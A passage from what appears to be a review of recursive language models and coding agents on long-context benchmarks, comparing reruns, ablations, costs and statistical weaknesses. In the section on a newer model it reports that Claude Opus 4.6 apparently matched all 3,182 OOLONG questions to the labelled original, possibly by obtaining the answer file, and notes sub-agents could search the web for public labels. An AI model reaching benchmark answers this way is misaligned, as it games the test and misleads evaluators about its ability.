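Only the last of these clearly concerns recursion. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Qwen3-Coder, which rebuilt a finished list five times. The print statement resembles the misused FINAL markers in their training data. A harness that checked an answer's form before accepting it would catch many such errors.

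### Two hundred questions with GPT-5

Cao and colleagues compared five ways of reading with GPT-5, on about 200 questions per benchmark. They ran the RLM with its original settings. Each cell of the table gives the score, then the average cost per question. The last column covers Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions that the systems had to answer from a Wikipedia corpus far too large for any context window.

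| Method | Synthetic OOLONG | Real OOLONG | LongBench-v2 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input, tokens | 536,000 | 385,000 | 188,000 | whole corpus |
| "Full context" | 59.2, $1.42 | 22.5, $0.77 | 61.0, $0.43 | 27.0, $0.13 |
| One-step retrieval | 45.5, $0.05 | 13.4, $0.03 | 50.5, $0.02 | 47.0, $0.01 |
| Search agent | 31.4, $0.09 | 19.1, $0.17 | 59.0, $0.06 | 49.0, $0.03 |
| RLM | 64.4, $0.92 | 23.1, $0.09 | 54.0, $0.36 | 55.3, $0.63 |
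| Codex (coding agent) | 71.8, $0.19 | 33.7, $0.42 | 61.5, $0.13 | 56.0, $0.11 |

The RLM's lead over "full context" shrinks to 5 points on synthetic OOLONG and less than 1 point on real OOLONG, and on LongBench-v2 the RLM trails by 7 points. With 200 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, or somewhat less because both systems answered the same questions, so none of the three differences is clearly more than chance. These results are compatible with the original study's 12-point gain on synthetic OOLONG, but not with a gain of that size on LongBench-v2.

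The low cost on real OOLONG suggests that the RLM did not read most of the transcripts. At GPT-5-mini's price of $0.25 per million input tokens, $0.094 buys 376,000 tokens, slightly less than the average transcript, with nothing left for the root model or output. The root model probably relied on keyword searches, which do badly when players announce dice rolls and spells in many different ways.

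### Two faults in the baselines

The "full context" row combines single-pass results with results from the overlapping-window pipeline, which was used for inputs above 200,000 tokens. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), which reuses these scores, describes the sample as 199 questions across 13 lengths. If the lengths double from 1,000 to 4 million tokens and occur equally often, eight of the 13 fit into one call, so roughly three in five synthetic inputs were read in a single pass. Cao and colleagues do not report separate scores for these inputs.

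The overlapping windows were also poorly suited to OOLONG. An input of 536,000 tokens takes four windows, whose three overlaps contain 150,000 tokens in total. If the final call adds up the counts from all the windows, it counts over a quarter of the entries twice. This baseline was therefore likely to fail on long counting questions under OOLONG's scoring rule, even if GPT-5 classified every entry correctly. The overlaps also add to its cost. A split reader with separate chunks, whose counts a script adds up, would be a much stronger baseline to compare with the RLM on the longest inputs.

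The other fault is that the baseline saw only a random sample of the documents in the largest collections, Natural Questions and BrowseComp-Plus. Its 27% on Natural Questions therefore mostly reflects what GPT-5 remembers about famous facts. The RLM beat the baseline by 28 points on this benchmark, but even one-step retrieval beat it by 20, at less than a cent per question.

LongBench-v2 is the fairest comparison because its average input is below the 200,000-token threshold. It is also the only one of the four benchmarks where the RLM did worse than "full context".

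### A coding agent with no sub-calls

Cao and colleagues gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, no advice on how to read long texts. It scored higher than the RLM on all four benchmarks and cost less on all but real OOLONG. It beat "full context" by 12.5 and 11.3 points on the two halves of OOLONG, and each lead is about two and a half standard errors. Cao and colleagues did not run the RLM on BrowseComp-Plus because it would have taken too long. On that benchmark, Codex answered 88.5% of the questions correctly at $0.70 per question, while the search agent answered 72.5% correctly at $0.24.

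The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 17.3% over the best published results. Most of this comes from real OOLONG, where scores are so low that a 13-point gain is a 56% improvement. Without that benchmark, the average is about 8%.

Codex's methods varied widely between benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, it mostly searched. In one question, it had to identify a professional gamer. The clues to the company behind the game were that a founder's wife is a parenting expert and that her university dates from the 1930s. Codex searched for Riot Games and its founders, found one founder's wife, checked her degree, and then moved on to a player of the company's game Valorant. The question does not name Riot Games, so GPT-5 must have guessed the company from its own knowledge. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend partly on the quality of such guesses.

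On OOLONG, Codex rarely searched and instead wrote programs. For one synthetic question, it had to find the user with the most contradictory sentence pairs among 1,772 unlabeled pairs. Codex wrote about 300 lines of Python that looked for words such as "not" and "never" and for mismatched quantities, then counted the hits for each user. It also tried to install a small language model to classify the pairs, but the installation failed, so it fell back on the rules. These rules are a crude way to detect contradictions, but they can still identify the right user if the mistakes are spread evenly across users.

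On LongBench-v2, Codex searched for keywords and read short passages, writing almost no code. It took 17 steps to answer a question about "glacier mice" (balls of moss that roll across glaciers). Codex scored practically the same as "full context" at less than a third of the cost.

Cao and colleagues think Codex does well partly because coding agents are used to file systems. They tested this on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions by storing the documents either as separate files in a folder or together in one JSON file. Codex scored 89% with the folder and 83% with the single file. With the folder, it ran 18 searches per question instead of 31 and printed selected lines seven times as often. Six questions out of 100 is a small difference. JSON also stores each document as one long line, which makes it hard to print part of a document, so line breaks may explain the result more than folders do.

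Adding a retriever, which ranks passages by how well they match a query, did not reliably help Codex. Cao and colleagues added either a keyword ranker (BM25) or a ranker based on Gemini embeddings, which compares meanings. In nine comparisons, the score fell in eight and stayed the same in one. Most of the drops were small, but on BrowseComp-Plus the keyword ranker lowered the score from 88.5% to 78.5%, which is unlikely to be chance. With a retriever, Codex ran 8 to 10 of its own searches per question instead of 15. Cao and colleagues suspect that it relied on the ranking and missed documents its own searches would have found, but they leave the cause open.

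### A newer model, and a leak in OOLONG

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) provide some support for the coding-agent result with a stronger model. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 on the OOLONG dataset Zhang and colleagues had used, at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Claude Code averaged 70.3, about 25 points more than Opus 4.6 in a single pass. Volt, an agent made by their company, Voltropy, averaged 74.8. Volt has a tool that applies one prompt to every entry in a list, so the model doesn't have to write the loop itself.

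Claude Code led the single pass by 13 points at 8,000 tokens, 26 at 16,000 and 47 at 1 million. Context rot is unlikely to explain a 13-point lead on so short an input. Exact counting by code is a more likely reason. The single pass may also have been at a disadvantage because the model may not have reasoned at length before answering. Ehrlich and Blackman do not make clear whether it did, and they had no reasoning traces for it.

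Ehrlich and Blackman also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the dataset. In one Claude Code run, the model wrote that all 3,182 questions matched the labelled original and gave the exact count. They attribute this to memory, though a perfect match on 3,182 questions sounds more like the agent had obtained the labelled file. Removing such runs lowered Claude Code's average from 72.0 to 70.3. They could not check the single pass in the same way. Every OOLONG result for an agent with tools, including those for Codex, is open to the same doubt because the underlying datasets are public.

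### Other implementations and other texts

Prime Intellect wrote its own version of the RLM and tested it mainly with GPT-5-mini, on 50 prompts per condition. In this version, sub-calls can run in parallel, and the root model must put its answer in a variable and mark it as ready. The company is enthusiastic about the design and plans to train models for it, so its negative results deserve particular attention.

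Prime Intellect found that the RLM scored far higher than a single pass on real OOLONG. It scored lower on synthetic OOLONG, where Zhang and colleagues had reported their gains, and fell further behind when the prompt advised it to rely on sub-calls. INTELLECT-3, the company's own model, showed the same pattern. The setup favoured the RLM because the API rejected single-pass prompts that were too long, and these scored zero. The RLM lost on synthetic OOLONG despite this advantage, which also makes its gain on real OOLONG less striking. That gain was clearest at 300,000 to 400,000 tokens, around GPT-5-mini's input limit.

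On web research questions, tips on how to divide the work helped one model and harmed another. GPT-5-mini did worse as an RLM than as an ordinary agent until it received the tips. As an RLM, GLM 4.6 got nearly double the ordinary agent's score without the tips, but just over half of it with them. On mathematics problems, where both versions could run Python and there was no long input, GPT-5-mini scored lower as an RLM. The RLM was slower in every test.

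The largest losses are on legal and policy texts. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of rules and the facts of a case, and asked for a result such as the tax someone owes or the fee for a suitcase. They built the RLM with DSPy, a programming library for language models, and allowed it ten turns and 50 sub-calls. The table gives percentages.

| Model and method | Tax owed | Airline fees | Tax, yes or no |
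|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 54.3 | 86.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.1, RLM | 11.4 | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.1, terminal agent | 69.2 | 88.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single pass | 24.9 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM | 2.9 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, single pass | 37.0 | 15.0 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, RLM | 17.1 | 3.8 | 66.1 |

Answers in these tasks depend heavily on combining information from different chunks. A fee may depend on a definition in one section, a weight limit in another and an exception in a third, so a sub-call that sees only one of them can confidently return a wrong number. The yes-or-no scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because guessing scores around 50.

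The terminal agent also had to look up the rules in a file, yet with GPT-5.1 it did better than the single pass, so keeping the rules outside the prompt can't be the whole problem. The agent read passages into its own context, where it could consider them together. But with both Qwen models, it too did worse than the single pass on the two numerical tasks. Dou and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off and do not report how many RLM runs ended without a usable answer. The fall from 86% to 12.5% is so steep that harness failures probably contributed.

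Two further sets of results deserve little weight. Roy and colleagues ran ordinary RLMs on nine open models as a baseline for their fixed program. The RLM beat a single pass in all 36 combinations of model and task, and took between 2.5 and 30 times as long on average. But their single-pass scores on S-NIAH, which both of Wang's models solved perfectly, never exceed 35.2%. Four of their eight single-pass and RLM scores for Qwen3-235B, including 44.0 and 56.5 on OOLONG, also match scores that Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-5. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so some of these figures are probably not measurements of Qwen3-235B. *π²* (2026) reports RLM scores for GPT-OSS-20B, but more than half of them are incomplete because the public RLM software overflowed the model's context window.

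### What the reruns confirm and contradict

Alizadeh and colleagues confirm that an RLM built on GPT-5 can answer most questions about collections far larger than the model's context window. Search agents and coding agents can also answer questions about collections that large.

Independent reruns give little support to the claim that an RLM also reads better when the input fits in the window. The RLM lost to a single pass on many of the shorter inputs that Alizadeh and colleagues tried, on LongBench-v2, on synthetic OOLONG with GPT-5-mini, and by a wide margin on rules about taxes and luggage. Each of these tests has different weaknesses, and in Prime Intellect's case they favoured the RLM. On real OOLONG the results conflict, with a large gain for GPT-5-mini and almost none for GPT-5.

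The original claim about cost holds only for some models and tasks. None of the reruns was designed to give the RLM and the single pass the same budget. The closest comparison is on LongBench-v2 in the study by Cao and colleagues, where the RLM cost $0.36 per question and scored 7 points lower than "full context", which cost $0.43. Codex matched the "full context" score for $0.13 without calling a model on any piece of the text, so it is unclear whether the RLM's sub-calls are worthwhile.

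## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the system

A recursive language model (RLM) combines context offloading, code and sub-calls, and it may also use more computation than a single pass. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Codex scored higher than the RLM without making any sub-calls, so some of these parts may matter little. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the score changes. Zhang and colleagues report the largest set of ablations, on the same four benchmarks as their main comparison.

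### Moving the text out of the prompt

Zhang and colleagues ran the coding agents OpenCode and Claude Code with the whole input in the prompt, and again with the input in a file. Each cell gives the score with the input in the prompt, then the score with the input in a file.

| Agent and model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18.0 / 64.0 | 0.0 / 94.0 | 32.0 / 52.0 | 3.1 / 4.8 |
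| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder | 12.0 / 40.0 | 0.0 / 58.0 | 36.0 / 24.0 | 0.0 / 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 12.0 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 84.0 | 40.2 / 48.0 | 0.1 / 6.5 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, where some or all inputs are too long for the prompt, offloading added between 28 and 94 points. Little beyond offloading seems necessary on these benchmarks, since OpenCode, running GPT-5 with access to the file, scored 2 to 3 points higher than the depth-1 RLM on both.

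On OOLONG, where inputs fit in the prompt, offloading the text raised GPT-5's score by 20 points and Opus 4.1's by 8 but lowered Qwen3-Coder's by 12. With the text in the prompt, GPT-5 in OpenCode scored 12 points below a plain single pass, so offloading put it only 8 points above the single pass, or about four questions out of 50.

Zhang and colleagues report a 13% median advantage for the RLM over Claude Code, but Claude Code ran on a different model. By the same calculation, the RLM's advantage over OpenCode with GPT-5 and the file is about 2%. The RLM has a large lead over OpenCode only on OOLONG-Pairs, where offloading added almost nothing.

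On OOLONG-Pairs, the RLM without sub-calls still scored 43.9 with GPT-5, while OpenCode scored 4.8 with the same model, the same access to the text and the ability to run code. Sub-calls therefore don't explain most of the gap between the two systems. A likely reason for it is that a coding agent normally has to type its final answer, while the RLM can return a variable. Letting OpenCode submit a file might close much of the gap.

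CodeAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and running Python, tests code execution without offloading. Its prompt contains the text, but the agent is instructed to include in every code block the data that block uses. To count OOLONG entries with code, the model would first have to retype them or their labels. With GPT-5, CodeAct scored 38.0 on OOLONG without sub-calls and 40.0 with them, while a single pass scored 44.0. Running code seems to help on this task only if the code can access the text. On the shorter OOLONG-Pairs inputs, CodeAct reached 24.7 without sub-calls and 28.4 with them, probably because GPT-5 could label the entries itself and give the code a short list of users.

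The comparison with compaction is less informative on the two OOLONG tasks, because their inputs fit in GPT-5's window. The compaction agent summarises the text whenever its window fills up, so on these tasks it probably had nothing to compact. Its scores, 46.0 and 0.1, and its costs are nearly the same as the single pass's. On CodeQA, the agent scored 58.0 with GPT-5, close to the RLM's 62.0, but cost $1.31 per question, compared with $0.11 for the RLM. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored 70.5, about 21 points below the RLM.

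### Removing the sub-calls

At recursion depth 0, the root model keeps the variable and the Python session but can't call another model. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated this ablation on three of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Original, no sub-calls | Original, sub-calls | Rerun, no sub-calls | Rerun, sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
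| OOLONG, GPT-5 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | – | – |
| CodeQA, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-Coder | 46.0 | 44.7 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | 43.5 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 17.3 | 23.1 | – | – |

On both CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, sub-calls helped GPT-5 in the original study and hurt it in the rerun, while the reverse happened with Qwen3-Coder. None of these differences exceeds 10 points. The simplest interpretation is that sub-calls matter little when a question depends on a few passages that a search can find.

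On OOLONG, sub-calls helped in all four comparisons. This makes sense because every entry needs a label, and keywords can't reliably identify, for example, a question about an abstract concept. Zhang and colleagues saw the RLM fall back on keyword rules when it had no sub-calls. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Sub-calls raised GPT-5's score by 20 points in the original experiment, about two standard errors, but by only 2.5 points in the rerun.

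The original ablation also changed the instructions. In the prompt with sub-calls, the worked examples pass every section of a text to a model. In the prompt without them, the main example searches for the words "magic" and "number" and prints the first 500 characters of each matching section. A root model that follows this example will do badly on OOLONG whether or not it could have read the entries itself. The harness also shortens printed output, so the root can't easily read the whole list. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a training study, includes a fairer version for inputs of this size, where the model has code but no sub-calls and may print the entire text.

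The conditions also differed in which model did the reading, which worked against recursion. GPT-5's sub-calls went to the weaker GPT-5-mini, whereas GPT-5 did all the reading when sub-calls were removed. Sub-calls still raised the score on OOLONG-Pairs and lowered the average cost from $0.69 to $0.33. In the rerun, a limit of 600 seconds per step may have cut off some long loops of sub-calls.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's gains. They cite Qwen3-Coder's scores on CodeQA, which were 20.0 in a single pass, 53.8 with code alone and 59.8 with sub-calls, so 85% of the gain came without recursion. But some of those inputs did not fit in a single pass, so much of that 85% may come from access to the full text. On OOLONG, where every input fits, the scores are 36.0, 39.1 and 45.7, and sub-calls account for two-thirds of the gain. With GPT-5,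 they account for a little over a quarter. The conclusion is therefore better supported for GPT-5 and for inputs too long for a single pass than for a weaker model labelling a long list.

### Deeper recursion

Zhang and colleagues also tested depths 2 and 3, at which sub-calls can themselves be RLMs. The depth is only an upper limit, so the root may leave the extra levels unused.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
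|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 clearly improved with depth only on OOLONG-Pairs, from 58.0 to 76.0. With 20 questions, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 15 points, though the steady rise from depth 0 makes chance a less likely explanation. It isn't clear why depth would help, since the task needs only one round of labelling. On questions with the same condition for both users, the rise corresponds to finding the right users with about 87% accuracy instead of 76%. A sub-call that can run code might check its labels well enough to produce that gain. The scores don't measure how often GPT-5 used the deeper levels.

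Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors for Qwen3-Coder's poor results at greater depths. The model wrote faulty code far more often than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. Each extra level adds models that have to write working code. If one session in ten fails and an answer depends on ten sessions, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time.

This explanation fits OOLONG, where Qwen3-Coder fell from 48.0 to 26.0 at depth 2. It doesn't fit BrowseComp-Plus, where the same change raised the score from 44.7 to 68.0. The rise is better established, because it was measured on 150 questions and the fall on 50. Qwen3-Coder's average score over the four benchmarks hardly changed, from 43.0 at depth 1 to 41.8 at depth 2 and 41.5 at depth 3. Perhaps a failed session does less harm in a search, where another session can still find the answer, than in a count, where the failed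 session's share of the total is lost.

Wang also found that a recursion depth of 2 lowered DeepSeek's scores and did not help Kimi K2, but the inputs were so short that there was little to divide.

### The effect of the instructions

Zhang and colleagues varied the worked examples in GPT-5's instructions for OOLONG. Showing GPT-5 complete RLM runs greatly improved its score, even when the runs came from an unrelated task. The examples also led to better first attempts at dividing the work. GPT-5 often recovered from a bad first attempt, but a good one still made a correct answer more likely.

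The researchers' tests on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems that require long chains of reasoning, support the same conclusion more strongly. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems in a single call and 50.6% as an RLM. When they told the root model to split each problem into steps, delegate every step and do no mathematics itself, the RLM solved 65.6%. Similar advice reduced the single call's score to 28.6%.

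Without the advice, the RLM raised GPT-5.2's score on chess problems from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its score on mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding the advice raised the mathematics score to 32.0%. These problems do not have long inputs, but the results show how much the effect of the same tools can depend on the instructions. The ablation without sub-calls changed both the tools and the instructions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the tools.

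### A full agent for each piece

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (June 2026), Lumer, Paul and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC replaced plain sub-calls with complete agents. A parent agent writes a script that divides the work and starts many sub-agents in parallel. Each has its own context window, can open files and run commands, and can start further sub-agents, up to a default depth of three. With a list of sentences, for example, one sub-agent might label a group of them by reading them, check the result with a script, and write it to a shared file for the parent to add up.

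Lumer and colleagues' system scored 81.4% with GPT-5 on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions (95% confidence interval 76.0 to 86.5), compared with a published score of 71.8% for Codex with GPT-5. They put the gain at 9.6 points, with an interval of 4.2 to 14.8. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system scored 89.8%.

The interval for the gain is too narrow because it treats the Codex score as exact. Lumer and colleagues took that score from Cao and colleagues instead of rerunning Codex. A score of 71.8% on 199 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. Including that error, and treating the two samples as independent, widens the interval to roughly 1.5 to 18 points. Using the same questions for both systems would narrow the interval, but the samples may differ, since the average input was 629,000 tokens in this test and 536,000 in the Codex test.

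Other features of the test may also have favoured the new system. An extra GPT-5 call rewrote each output in the required format, which matters on a benchmark that scores most answers by exact match. The sub-agents could also search the web, where the labelled datasets behind OOLONG are public. Lumer and colleagues give no cost figures for the GPT-5 system and did not test its parts separately, so the gain could come from the sub-agents, the answer formatting or more computing. They say their system beat the RLM because the RLM can't run code, but the RLM's design is based on running code.

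The results also don't show that the system is especially good at long inputs. Its average was about 94% over the seven lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and about 66% over the six from 131,000 to 4 million. At four of those six lengths, including 4 million, GPT-5 scored below Codex's overall average, although the text says it was ahead at 4 million. Codex's average includes short inputs, so a fair comparison would need its score at each length.

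### A fixed program instead of model-written code

Roy and colleagues tested the opposite change with their fixed program, λ-RLM. The model never writes code, and it influences the procedure only by picking a task type from a menu, such as search, classification or pairwise comparison. If the main difficulty in an ordinary RLM is programming, a fixed program should help weak models most.

The reported results follow that pattern. λ-RLM beat an ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task. It won all 12 with the weakest models, 11 of 12 with the middle group and 6 of 12 with the strongest. It was also three to six times faster. Four of its seven losses were on CodeQA, where a model that writes its own program can follow the structure of a repository.

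Roy and colleagues also replaced parts of λ-RLM and tested the results with Qwen3-8B on OOLONG. The complete system scored 48.3%. Choosing the number of chunks at random lowered the score to 31.5%. Having a model rather than code merge the counts lowered it to 43.6% and took nearly twice as long. Letting the model write the whole program gave 24.1%.

But the published algorithm can't have produced these results. It first checks whether the input fits in the model's context window and, if it does, sends the whole input in one call. Five of the nine models have 128,000-token windows, and apart from CodeQA, the inputs range from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For these models, λ-RLM should almost always have behaved like a single pass. Yet Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.4 on OOLONG-Pairs in a single pass and 50.7 with λ-RLM.

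The ablation on chunk numbers has a similar problem. Roy and colleagues prove that cutting each text into two chunks minimises cost, but they attribute some of the poor results with randomly chosen chunk numbers to two chunks being too few. Several of their baseline figures also appear to come from another study, so these experiments are weak evidence for fixed programs. Ehrlich and Blackman provide better evidence. Their agent Volt, which used a ready-made tool instead of a loop written by the model, beat Claude Code on OOLONG.

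### Choosing among several programs

Alizadeh and colleagues left the RLM's design alone and changed how many times it ran. In their method, SRLM, the model writes eight separate programs for the same question and reports its confidence, from 0 to 100, at each step. SRLM keeps the programs that gave the most common answer and ranks them by

*s* = Len × Σ ln(ν/100),

where Len is the number of tokens the model wrote and the sum runs over the confidence ν at each step. The best score is the one closest to zero. A program with two steps at 90% confidence and 2,000 tokens scores about −420. One with four steps at 80% and 3,000 tokens scores about −2,700, so SRLM prefers the shorter, more confident program.

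As defined, though, this ranking can rarely affect the result, because the programs it compares have all given the same answer unless two or more answers tied for most common. SRLM is therefore mostly a majority vote. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the full method beats a majority vote alone, which would require many ties or a procedure different from the one they describe.

Running eight programs instead of one raised the score in all 12 comparisons, by 5 to 23 points. With GPT-5 and no sub-calls, SRLM scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG, all higher than a single recursive run. The two methods had the same time budget, as Alizadeh and colleagues say, but only because the eight programs ran in parallel. They used roughly eight times as much computing as one, so the comparison can't show that self-reflection is a better use of computing than recursion.

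Comparing eight programs with sub-calls against eight without is fairer, though the costs may still differ. In this comparison, sub-calls raised Qwen3-Coder's scores on all three benchmarks by 6 to 10 points. They raised GPT-5's score by 5 points on OOLONG but lowered it by 5 on CodeQA and 2 on BrowseComp-Plus.

### Giving a single pass the same compute

Extra spending alone doesn't explain the RLM's results. On OOLONG with GPT-5, the RLM scored 56.0 and cost $0.43 per question, while CodeAct with sub-calls scored 40.0 and cost $0.85. But CodeAct had poor access to the text through code, so this comparison is a weak substitute for a control that runs several single passes and takes a vote on the answers. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues included that control.

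The closest evidence suggests that voting across repeated passes might not help. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024) found that voting on long-context tasks did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The proposed reason is that models favour certain positions, such as the beginning of the text, so they tend to make the same mistake on each pass.

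If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three passes is right about 65% of the time. If all three passes make the same errors, the vote stays at 60%. When the model is right only 40% of the time, voting over three independent passes lowers accuracy to about 35%. Separate reading programs may benefit more from voting because they can inspect different passages. However, the single-pass experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may have less positional bias.

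Tran and Kiela matched compute more directly in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) by giving single models and groups of agents the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before answering. The tests covered two sets of multi-step questions, three model families and five ways of organising the agents, including debates and parallel subtasks. Single models generally matched or beat the groups.

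*PACE* (2026) re-analyses the results for debate. With 100 thinking tokens, debate led the single model by 7.7 points, but the limit had cut off the reasoning of both systems. The single model led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

These experiments did not test RLMs, and a budget of thinking tokens leaves out the computation used to read the input, which can be most of the total when the input is long. Tran and Kiela also found an exception in which the groups could outperform a single model if that model's use of its context had deteriorated enough. Divided reading is supposed to address this problem.

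## Comparisons across task types and input lengths

If divided reading helps where a single model uses its context poorly, the gains should depend on some property of the task. That property could be the length of the input, the share of the input needed for the answer, how much the question requires combining information across chunks, or whether ordinary code can do most of the processing. The best tests of these predictors keep the system fixed and vary only the task.

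### Longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, both in a single pass and in a depth-1 RLM, on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs with inputs from 8,000 to about a million tokens. Single-pass GPT-5 performed well on longer S-NIAH inputs, but its accuracy fell on longer OOLONG inputs and began to fall at even shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. The decline came sooner on tasks where the required work grows faster with input length. The RLM declined more slowly and scored higher than single-pass GPT-5 on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens. It cost more on denser tasks, but its cost stayed within the same order of magnitude as GPT-5's.

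The comparison is fair for only part of this range, because inputs of 262,000 tokens just fit in GPT-5's window, while those of 524,000 and a million do not. On S-NIAH, GPT-5 makes few errors on inputs that fit, so the RLM's lead there must be small.

The steep fall on OOLONG-Pairs is probably also due to the length of the answers. If the number of qualifying users grows in proportion to the input, the number of pairs grows with the square of the input length. A question with 8,515 pairs at 32,000 tokens would then have about 530 at 8,000 tokens and nearly 9 million at a million tokens, which is more than any model could output.

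Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of documents in BrowseComp-Plus, using 20 questions. With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 correctly, and the version without sub-calls answered 18. GPT-5 became less accurate with more documents, even when a keyword search had selected them. Only the RLM and a search agent did reasonably well with 100 documents or more. But documents in this collection average about 8,000 tokens each, so GPT-5's context window holds only about 33.

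Alizadeh and colleagues often saw an RLM lose to a single pass below 131,000 tokens, so the crossover at 16,000 tokens is probably specific to the tasks in the sweep, and users can't treat it as a general rule.

### Short documents

Many documents that people ask about are near or below that crossing. In *SEER*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested an RLM on seven sets of questions about such texts, as a baseline for their system, which reads text as images. They compared RLM-Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the root role, with a single pass by Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

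| Question set | Average prompt, tokens | Single pass | RLM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 5,100 | 43.86 | 35.61 | −8.25 |
| NarrativeQA | 29,900 | 27.08 | 16.65 | −10.43 |
| MultiFieldQA, English | 7,000 | 47.61 | 43.58 | −4.03 |
| MultiFieldQA, Chinese | 4,100 | 60.64 | 50.72 | −9.92 |
| HotpotQA | 12,900 | 65.60 | 51.84 | −13.76 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 7,200 | 73.62 | 61.74 | −11.88 |
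| MuSiQue | 15,700 | 47.32 | 38.04 | −9.28 |
| Mean | | 52.25 | 42.60 | −9.65 |

The RLM lost on all seven. Xu and colleagues suggest that separate sub-calls break chains of evidence across passages. They don't count the result against RLMs in general, because these texts fit in one context window and RLMs are designed for much longer ones.

As a share of the single pass's score, the loss is nearly the same on the three multi-step sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) as on the four sets of questions about a single document, at 19% and 18%. The average loss in points is larger on the multi-step sets, at 11.6 against 8.2, but the single pass also scores higher on them. Broken chains should hurt multi-step questions more, so something that affects both kinds of question must account for most of the loss.

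A likely cause is the model itself. It is small for the root role, and Xu and colleagues limited it to eight turns and 2,048 tokens per reply. Its training runs also came only from English tasks, which may be why it lost more on the Chinese version of MultiFieldQA than on the English one. The result is good evidence against using this small RLM on short documents, but weak evidence about how a stronger model would perform.

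### Six tasks of about the same length

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, come closest to holding length constant while the task changes. They built four tasks with inputs on the scale of 128,000 tokens:

- **Memo conflicts.** Among 700 memos, find the 15 that contradict what other memos imply together. For example, one memo says that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101, another gives her a slot on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third puts the teacher of that course on Friday at 2 p.m.
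- **Program pairs.** Among 200 Python programs, find the five pairs that give the same outputs for the same inputs. Each correct program has near copies that behave slightly differently.
- **People search.** Find the five people out of 160 who meet three to five conditions, using evidence scattered over many documents.
- **Program tracing.** Work out the result of an eight-step program from 320 shuffled records of earlier computations. The output of each step determines which record to look for next.

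They also tested 50 questions each from synthetic OOLONG and LongBench-v2 at similar lengths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average cost for GPT-5.6-sol in a single pass, as an RLM, and in mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that works through shell commands.

| Task | Single pass | RLM | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo conflicts | 44, $1.17 | 92, $7.23 | 100, $0.58 |
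| OOLONG | 64, $0.69 | 78, $3.70 | 86, $0.22 |
| LongBench-v2 | 62, $0.53 | 62, $0.64 | 68, $0.19 |
| People search | 58, $0.69 | 44, $0.66 | 42, $0.32 |
| Program tracing | 94, $0.65 | 76, $1.47 | 88, $1.02 |
| Program pairs | 44, $0.78 | 2, $7.86 | 42, $1.34 |

With the same model and nearly the same length, the RLM's effect ranges from a gain of 48 points to a loss of 42, so length can't explain the differences between these tasks. All the scores are multiples of two, which suggests 50 questions per task. If so, the results for memo conflicts and program pairs are about six standard errors from zero, and the loss on program tracing is about two and a half. The differences on OOLONG and people search could be due to chance, although the 14-point gain on OOLONG is close to the 12 points that Zhang and colleagues reported with GPT-5.

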